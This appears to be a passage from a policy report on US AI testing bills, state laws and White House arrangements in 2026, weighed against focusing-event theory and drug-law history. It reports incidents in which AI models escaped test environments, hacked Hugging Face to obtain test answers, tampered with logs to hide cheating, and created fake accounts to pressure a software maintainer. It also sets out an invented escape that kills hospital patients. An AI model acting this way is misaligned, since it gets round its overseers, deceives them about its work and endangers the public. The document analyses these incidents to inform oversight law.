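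The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and LegisLetter's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, showed no further action as of mid-2026. Neither sponsor chaired that committee, and Kefauver and Grassley had also depended on other chairmen to move their drug bills.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that he eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, a text published for comment before introduction, and in July they introduced its main part as the FRONTIER Act. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess developers. The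 bill addresses "catastrophic risk", which U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Two stronger bills appeared late in the year, and Trahan revised hers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three bills. The table also includes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

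| Bill | Stage | Who assesses models | Government power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced September 2025 | Energy Department | Can stop only developers that refuse to take part |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, later revised | Licensed private organisations | Can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Introduced late 2026 | Private organisations | Must approve a model before release |
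| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, late 2026 | Government evaluators inside companies | Can block a dangerous model |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the premarket approval that Congress created for drugs in 1962. The SAFE AI Act goes further in another respect, because its evaluators would test a model before the developer's own staff could use it. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time in this field.

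### State laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents". As passed, the California law gave them 15 days to report and the New York law 72 hours. Both laws mostly leave testing to the developer. Illinois has since adopted SB 315, which adds mandatory third-party audits, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

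LawAI finds it "far from clear" that any of these three laws required OpenAI to report the July hack, the year's best-known incident. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, but another company might not have.

### The White House's voluntary arrangements

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order providing for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share new models with the government for review. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Trump could not have made the reviews compulsory without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

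In practice, companies may have had little choice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an unofficial approval system. It cites the withdrawal of public access to Anthropic's model Fable and the apparent restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but was still keeping it secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asked which models it covered.

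On 29 September AI companies made further voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

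Companies have promised to meet the December deadline but are not legally required to, and a later president could drop the whole accord. The accord could help a testing law by getting companies used to auditors. It could also hinder one, since Kingdon observed that policy windows close when officials feel they have dealt with a problem.

### Did any event of 2026 meet Birkland's definition?

During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing AI models, to find the test answers. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, says nobody had instructed the models to do this and that Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion before it learned who was responsible. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security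 Incident* reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of harm to its public models or datasets. The publicity was much greater than the damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes "mass attention" and a worldwide debate about oversight.

Also in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October, says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment that month.

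The autumn cyberattacks did more damage but had no single date. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches, though not all, probably involved AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure since at least October.

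| Birkland's test | Hugging Face hack | UK institute's test | Autumn cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | No, built up over weeks |
| Relatively rare | At first | Uncertain | No |
| Harmful, or reveals possible harm | Mainly possible harm | Possible harm | Actual harm |
| Definable area or community | Hugging Face and its users | One software project | Too widespread |
| Public and policymakers learn together | Roughly | Probably not | Gradually |

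The Hugging Face hack best fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but such incidents soon became less rare. Within about two weeks, the newsletter *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reported that a Meta model and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped from their test environments. Repetition makes each incident less of a focusing event in Birkland's sense, though it may strengthen the case for a law. Advocacy groups cited the summer's "wave" of incidents when they wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to demand compulsory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026).

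The hack also only partly meets the criterion of simultaneous knowledge. Congress and the public heard about it at about the same time, but they heard from OpenAI, the company responsible, which had time to prepare its account. A commentary in Lawfare argues that OpenAI described its models as so capable and determined that "the apology doubles as an advertisement".

In the British test, a government institute almost certainly knew about the model's conduct before the public did. Kingdon would call the autumn attacks an indicator. They also provide weaker support for testing laws, because many attackers used cheap models that anyone can download, while the bills target a few developers of the most advanced models.

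It is too early to say whether the Hugging Face hack was a focusing event by Birkland's two-year measure, but legislators already mention it. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) of companies whose "own models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

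### What the hack added to a waiting bill

Most of the work on the FRONTIER Act came before OpenAI disclosed the hack, though news reports linked the two because the bill's sponsors introduced it two days after the disclosure. The printed bill carries a time stamp from the morning of 22 July, and the file name of Trahan's summary gives the date as 21 July, the day of the disclosure, so the sponsors had probably already planned to introduce it that week. The text came from the 269-page June draft, which makes it a pre-drafted bill. According to LawAI, Trahan decided to support that draft because of the announcement of how good Anthropic's Mythos was at hacking, so it did not take actual harm to persuade her.

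The pre-drafted text did not fully cover the new problem, just as the food and drug bill had not in 1937. The hack took place during a developer's own test of its models, so a rule requiring more tests could add to the danger unless it also set requirements for containing the models. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add containment language to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

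Another bill that followed the hack, the Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security respond to dangerous incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. But according to TechRepublic, an incident generally had to occur outside structured testing to qualify, so the bill may not cover the hack that helped inspire it. The vaccine law of 1902 similarly failed to cover the St. Louis serum.

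The clearest change between July and December was in how federal bills treated state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but none of the three newest bills would override stronger state laws. The incidents may have helped change what Congress would consider, but so may the November election or the July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing AI development. The timing doesn't show which of these contributed.

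### OpenAI says the window is open

On 9 September, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used Kingdon's term "policy window" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane called for compulsory national safety rules, including common testing and independent assessment, and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. Until then, Lehane said, OpenAI would support state laws, including some bills it had previously declined to endorse.

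Lehane's window differs in part from Kingdon's. The essay describes a limited time to set up safeguards before AI outgrows the institutions that govern it, and its main evidence is the progress of OpenAI's own models. That window closes as the technology advances, even if public attention stays high, whereas Kingdon's closes when attention or political support is lost. Both could be open at once, but rapid progress in AI does not show that Congress is ready to pass a law.

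Reports from that month conflict on whether Congress was ready. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) said the bill would have placed a "duty of care" on developers and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 15 September, Solender (2026) described Hawley and Blumenthal pressing for a vote on their bill in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Roll Call's judgement has held up better so far, since the duty-of-care bill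 is not among the three serious ones that Hashim and colleagues counted in December.

### Companies as policy entrepreneurs

Lehane is one of several company leaders now acting as policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

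On a favourable reading, these leaders see the danger first and are asking for limits that they can't safely adopt alone because a competitor might not follow. Some of their proposals would be costly, and their employees have asked for something similar. Schiff welcomed the companies' calls for regulation in September and found the idea of placing independent monitors inside the companies promising, but wanted a law to require it (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

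A less favourable reading is that companies expect some law to pass and want to write it, as the medicine makers' lawyers did in the 1930s. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile of Lehane, stresses a long career in damage control, but the details of the companies' proposals are better evidence. OpenAI's plan for federal regulation would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. Delay also worked in the company's favour under the 1938 drug law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's proposed requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up.

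Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, gives sceptics more evidence. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the government would have to ask a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the government or the evaluators. The apple growers wanted much the same in 1938. The draft would also have overridden several state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson called the company's policies "sensible", though the company later said it would revise the language on state laws.

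Amodei's November plan was much tougher, which suggests that Anthropic either had responded to criticism or had never treated the draft as final. Sacks also needs to explain more clearly who would benefit from the capture he alleges. Capture usually means that large companies support rules that burden smaller rivals, but the FRONTIER Act applies to developers that spend heavily on AI research, and Lehane wants to exempt start-ups. The companies have more to gain from replacing strict state laws with a mild federal one. How they respond to bills that leave state laws in force will therefore be a better test of their motives than their general support for regulation.

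### Which of Kingdon's streams are ready?

The problem stream is the most advanced. Officials can point to the rise in cyberattacks, the well-publicised Hugging Face hack, and warnings from the people who build the models, but they have not agreed on what the problem is. Preventing a model from escaping a laboratory requires containment and supervision during development, whereas countering criminals who use AI requires better computer security and controls on access. Pre-release testing helps with both problems but is not enough to solve either.

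The policy stream contains plenty of draft legislation. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills by mid-September, though many have nothing to do with testing. Supporters have done some softening up by publishing the June draft and the SAFE AI Act for comment. The three newest bills all provide for a regulator in the Commerce Department, regular evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. They differ on whether officials or private organisations should do the testing, and whether a developer needs permission before release. Unlike the SAFE AI Act, the FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Congress could settle these points in a few weeks of bargaining, as it did with the drug bill in August 1962, but only if most members already wanted a law.

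Politics is the least ready, although public opinion is favourable. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of Americans held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" can mean almost anything, and these answers don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. Polls in 2013 found similar support for background checks on gun buyers, and the Senate bill still failed.

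Bipartisan support is thin. The original FRONTIER Act had Republican and Democratic sponsors, but Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised one. He wanted a single federal rule in place of state laws, and the revised bill no longer includes that. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three newest bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Republicans who trust the president to use his unofficial control over releases may also see a law as less urgent.

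This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill still pending will die. The Democrats, who won the election, then take over the majority and the committee chairs (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had already published principles in October that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Because the date of this political window is known in advance, supporters of testing can prepare for it whether or not another incident occurs. Trump could veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

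## Should AI testing proposals be kept ready for a future crisis?

The case for keeping an AI testing bill ready has four premises: a serious AI incident is likely, public attention to it will be brief, officials will use whatever proposals are at hand, and a text prepared in advance will be better than an improvised one. The premises don't all have to be certain, because preparation is cheap. If each has an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones hold, a draft has about a 41% chance of proving useful. That would easily justify paying a few lawyers to keep it up to date.

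### How strong are the premises?

More incidents are very likely. In AI policy, a *warning shot* is an alarming event, short of a catastrophe, that might persuade people to act. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the year's incidents warning shots and added, "Next time, we may not be so lucky" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

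It is less certain that people will recognise AI as the cause of a disaster. Nobody has settled the origin of COVID-19, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a virus designed with AI might show no sign of it. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, expects the same problem with cyberattacks, because an attack that relied on AI may look like the work of unusually skilled people. Questions about the attackers' tools would come long after the power cuts. Leicht therefore wants policy organisations to get better at tracing AI's part in a disaster while people are still paying attention.

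Attention fades quickly after most disasters, but it may last longer for AI. Members of Congress were still producing new bills months after the Hugging Face hack in July, partly because other incidents followed it. Alarm about Vioxx also lasted for three years. If attention to AI lasts that long, drafters will have time to write a bill from scratch, and one drafted in advance will be less useful.

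*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London research institute Chatham House, provides the best evidence that officials use what already exists. It compares the responses to the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act together. In the pandemic, the World Health Organization could not enforce anything, and countries improvised separately. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up the use of existing procedures but rarely create new ones. They chose the three cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

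The drug laws only partly support the premise that prepared text is better. Negotiators wrote the 1962 definition of "substantial evidence" only after the thalidomide story broke, so their experience of earlier drafting may have mattered as much as the drafts.

### What advocates want to prepare

Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States and China are too competitive to agree on binding AI rules in normal times. They want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements that countries could adopt after a crisis, and call this approach "second-best".

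The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It added limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States had led work on a full draft, which was ready years before enough governments supported it. Countries had also used informal talks to try out ideas without committing themselves. According to the paper, the draft sped up agreement on protecting the ozone layer, but HFCs do little damage to ozone, and the amendment's main purpose was to slow global warming.

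This is good evidence for having a text ready, but weaker evidence for having one ready for a crisis. Governments came to agree on the HFC draft without a disaster. The Montreal Protocol also already had members and a procedure for amendments, whereas AI has no comparable treaty. In American politics, the new Congress that meets in January 2027 is a closer parallel to the HFC case than a crisis would be.

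Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for an off-the-shelf agreement. Governments must settle its scope, main duties, wording and an outline of its enforcement in advance. The agreement must be modular, so officials can choose the parts that fit the crisis. It must also be able to rely on existing enforcement bodies. They suggest adding "red lines", kinds of AI risk that governments agree beforehand to treat as unacceptable. They also call for national emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, subject to the courts.

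A university student's column for The Progressive calls for "prepared legislation on the shelf" and for legal authority, granted in advance, to shut down a dangerous AI system. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that hardly anyone is working on how to respond to ambiguous incidents, and that people who decide on a response beforehand are less likely to panic or bend the evidence to suit themselves. An advocacy group could apply this by writing a checklist for the two or three crises it considers most likely, including which officials to call on the first day, though it would need to have met those officials already.

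*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that Congress should avoid strict AI rules for now and spend heavily on preparing the government to make them later. Winter and Bullock wrote it in April, three months before the Hugging Face hack. They think that nobody can yet tell which rules advanced AI will need, and that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They would start by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, a basis in law, more money and wider duties. They also recommend compulsory reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, better security at AI companies, and a "reserve corps" of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency.

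The history of the 1962 law supports their point about lead times, since the FDA made little progress on older drugs until it brought in outside specialists. But Congress has often paid for expertise only after passing a law that required it, so advocates who wait for a well-staffed regulator before proposing rules might wait a long time. The Hygienic Laboratory, for example, was small until the 1902 vaccine law gave it more to do.

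One objection to building capacity first is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that hiring staff and collecting information are hard to abuse, and that Congress and the White House can supervise the agencies. But they leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this danger. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused emergency powers to punish the company over a contract negotiation. They admit that officials might need the same powers in a real emergency.

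This conflicts with Chatham House and the student's column, which both argue for putting such powers in place before a crisis. Congress is most likely to grant emergency powers just after a disaster, when few members want to argue about limits. So the limits may be the part of a bill that most needs to be written in advance, even by people who hope Congress never grants the powers.

### Objections to relying on a crisis

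A crisis can lead officials to the wrong remedy. Leicht compares this to the Maginot Line. France built these fortifications along its German border for an infantry assault like those of the First World War, but in 1940 German motorised forces went around them. Similarly, an early AI scandal might be about faked videos and leave Congress with rules that do nothing about more dangerous systems. Leicht thinks the first big shock matters most, because politicians take positions then and stick to them.

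A bill written for last year's danger could fail to address the next one. Drafters can guard against this by revising the bill often and dividing it into parts that Congress can pass separately. The drug laws also suggest that Congress can strengthen its first response later, since it passed a stronger law in 1962 than in 1938. But that took 24 years, which would be far too slow for AI.

In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, warns against expecting a disaster to rescue a weak movement. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people don't believe the explanation. Elmore concludes that a disaster helps only if campaigners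 have already persuaded enough people of what it would mean.

A reader replied that campaigners could still keep policy proposals in reserve and build relationships for when officials are listening. Elmore agreed with these suggestions, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis. The food and drug bill of the 1930s supports both suggestions. By the time of the elixir deaths, it had already been drafted and a coalition of women's organisations had backed it for years.

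Campaigners for AI rules would also need to address concerns about China. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate freely. Having a bill ready would not settle this disagreement, and a frightening incident might strengthen either side.

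The first disaster might also be too large to learn from. Leicht argues that improving safeguards may stop careless or amateur attackers but leave gaps for determined groups, whose attacks would do more harm. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds that a severe pandemic might leave governments too busy to regulate AI, while AI development continued almost as fast. The incidents of 2026 weaken this objection for cyberattacks, because several alarming events did little damage. They are less relevant to biological weapons, where there may be no small incident first. If a catastrophe came without warning, a pre-drafted bill would be of little use but would have done no harm.

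Keeping proposals ready could do harm if it gave people an excuse to wait. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that there may be no event that produces an adequate response, and that governments should act now. This is a strong argument against holding back a bill that could pass today, but a weaker one against keeping a bill ready when it can't pass today, since introducing and revising such a bill is part of softening up.

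The choice is harder when Congress could pass a weak law immediately. Supporters might accept it and plan to improve it later, but Winter and Bullock note that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so they may never get the chance. Winter and Bullock worry most about a law that overrides state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones, which would leave fewer options open than passing no law.

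AI may also change faster than anyone can revise a draft. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Winter and Bullock argue that an agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature. They acknowledge the drawback that unelected officials would decide whom the law covers. The fixed threshold was probably meant to reassure small companies that the bill did not cover them.

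Technical change can also make a law's requirements outdated. Hobbhahn urged senators to preserve people's ability to inspect how models reason. When Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. A bill that relied on officials reading a model's reasoning might be obsolete before it passed, unless it also restricted how developers trained their models.

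Finally, people with other aims can use the same crisis. A wave of cyberattacks might lead Congress to restrict open models, which anyone can download and run. That could be reasonable if attackers relied on them, but testing could easily drop out of the discussion. Bills drafted in advance can also include other measures. ArcaMax reports that the House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. A member who wanted only its testing rules would have had to accept the override too or persuade the sponsors to remove it.

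### A worked example: an escape during testing

Suppose that in 2028 a developer is testing how well an unreleased AI model can hack. Several hundred copies escape the test environment and break into a company that runs prescription software for hospitals. They alter the company's logs to hide what they did. Hospitals lose access to the software for two days, and several patients die after receiving the wrong medicine.

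Something close to this happened in July 2026, though without the deaths. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in its cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

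Suppose also that Congress had passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025, as introduced in the Senate, a year before the invented incident. The table lists the bill's main clauses.

| Clause | Effect on the invented incident |
|---|---|
| No release unless the developer takes part in government testing | None, because the developer had not released the model |
| Fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules | None, because the developer had not broken them |
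| Developers must hand over code, training data and model weights on request | Helps investigators afterwards |
| Government tests for deception and evading shutdown | Might give a warning, if officials had tested this model or a similar one |
| Recommendations to Congress on permanent oversight | Might lead to a better law in time |

None of the clauses would have been certain to prevent the deaths. Government tests offer the best chance, but the developer could have ignored a bad result, or the model could have escaped from the test. The ban on release would not have applied to the real hack either, because the model that escaped was a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

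Rules on how developers run their own tests would have been more useful. A bill could require a test network with no route to the internet, activity logs that the agents can't alter, and staff who watch the test and can stop it. At the hearing, Hobbhahn recommended stronger monitoring during training and testing as well as after release. Drafters have known since July 2026 that these rules are missing, so they could write them before another incident.

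After the deaths in the invented hospital case, Congress would probably add other clauses in a hurry, several of which were discussed at the September hearing. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure. Strict liability would apply to the hospital case and give developers a reason to contain their tests. But drafters would have to decide who pays if the software company had ignored a known security flaw, and a hurried Congress might leave that to the courts.

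Members would probably also want a power to shut models down. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide one, though perhaps not for a model still in testing. Some members might propose limits on open models too, even though nobody outside the company could have downloaded this one.

A bill can look like a hasty reaction to a crisis even when it was drafted beforehand. US Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp from 13 July 2026, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed the hack. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. The hack helped to bring the bill attention but did not prompt the first draft, which may be why the bill fits the hack so poorly.

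A different incident would need different clauses. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security company Dragos, told senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A law on testing AI models would not make a utility change its default passwords, and it might not affect an attacker who used a model from another country.

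Congress could limit hasty additions by first passing only the parts of a pre-drafted bill that fit the known facts. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine the systemic failures behind such incidents to inform regulation. The bill could require an investigation with a deadline, and Congress could postpone the more disputed clauses until the findings are ready.

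### What a maintained draft would need

The drug laws support some features of a good draft more strongly than others.

| Feature | Evidence from the drug laws | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions that survive technical change | The 1938 Act defined a new drug by whether experts recognised it as safe, not by its chemistry | Fairly well, though AI changes faster |
| A named agency with staff | The FDA could not review older drugs after 1962 without outside specialists | Well |
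| Reliable funding | Review times fell after companies began paying fees in 1992 | Fairly well |
| Deadlines | The 1962 law set none for finishing the review of older drugs, which dragged on for decades | Well |
| A review date | The expiry of the fee law helped to pass the 2007 safety law | By one case |
| Separable parts | The Senate passed the new-drug rules as a separate bill in 1938 | Weakly |

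An AI bill could copy the approach to definitions by stating its purpose, such as covering models that could cause catastrophic harm, and letting an agency set and update the technical threshold. There is a useful precedent in the FDA's 1970 regulation on well-controlled studies, which put detailed scientific standards in a rule rather than a statute. But the agency took eight years to write it, so an AI bill should include a temporary threshold that applies until the agency sets its own.

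The Hawley–Blumenthal bill names an agency, the Energy Department, but provides no new money, according to *Review* (2025), a post on a blog about chemical plant security. Chatham House proposes giving formal crisis duties to government AI institutes, which already test models with developers' cooperation. Winter and Bullock say Britain's institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI, and that both still spend too little. Pay is a particular problem, because AI companies can offer experts many times a government salary.

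Fees from developers could provide steadier funding, as they did for the FDA, but whether they would work for AI is conjecture. The FDA collects fees from a large industry, while Winter and Bullock estimate that an earlier federal reporting rule for the most advanced models would have covered about five companies. An agency that depended on five companies for its budget might hesitate to offend any of them. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the fees in law and paying part of the agency's budget from taxes.

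A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the agency misses it. For AI, the 1938 rule of release by default would reward developers for overwhelming a small staff with material. The 1962 rule of no release without approval could keep a harmless model off the market because the agency was short of staff. A draft bill might let officials extend the deadline once if they gave a reason, though the drug laws provide no direct evidence that this would work for AI.

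The review date should put pressure on the people who would otherwise resist the law, as the expiry of the FDA's fees did. AI developers might be glad to see testing rules expire, so a safer bill could keep those rules in force and put an expiry date on something developers value, such as a single federal standard in place of state laws. The bill could also require Congress to vote on changes by a fixed date, but one Congress can't reliably force a later one to vote.

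The case for dividing a draft bill into parts for different kinds of incident is mostly conjecture. The parts could cover containing models during tests, evaluation before release, incident reporting and emergency orders. Congress could then respond to a model's escape without also passing rules written for a biological attack. But bills often pass because they combine measures that different members want, so a part that nobody urgently needs may not pass on its own.

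Someone also has to keep the text current. None of the drug cases had a bill that its owners revised on a schedule while waiting for a disaster. Chatham House recommends practice exercises in which officials respond to an invented crisis. Drafters could use these twice a year to test their bill against several kinds of incident and rewrite any clause that failed. They should probably publish each version. Cavers thought the secrecy around the 1933 drug bill caused lasting suspicion. Publishing also gives critics time to find mistakes, though opponents could use that time to organise.
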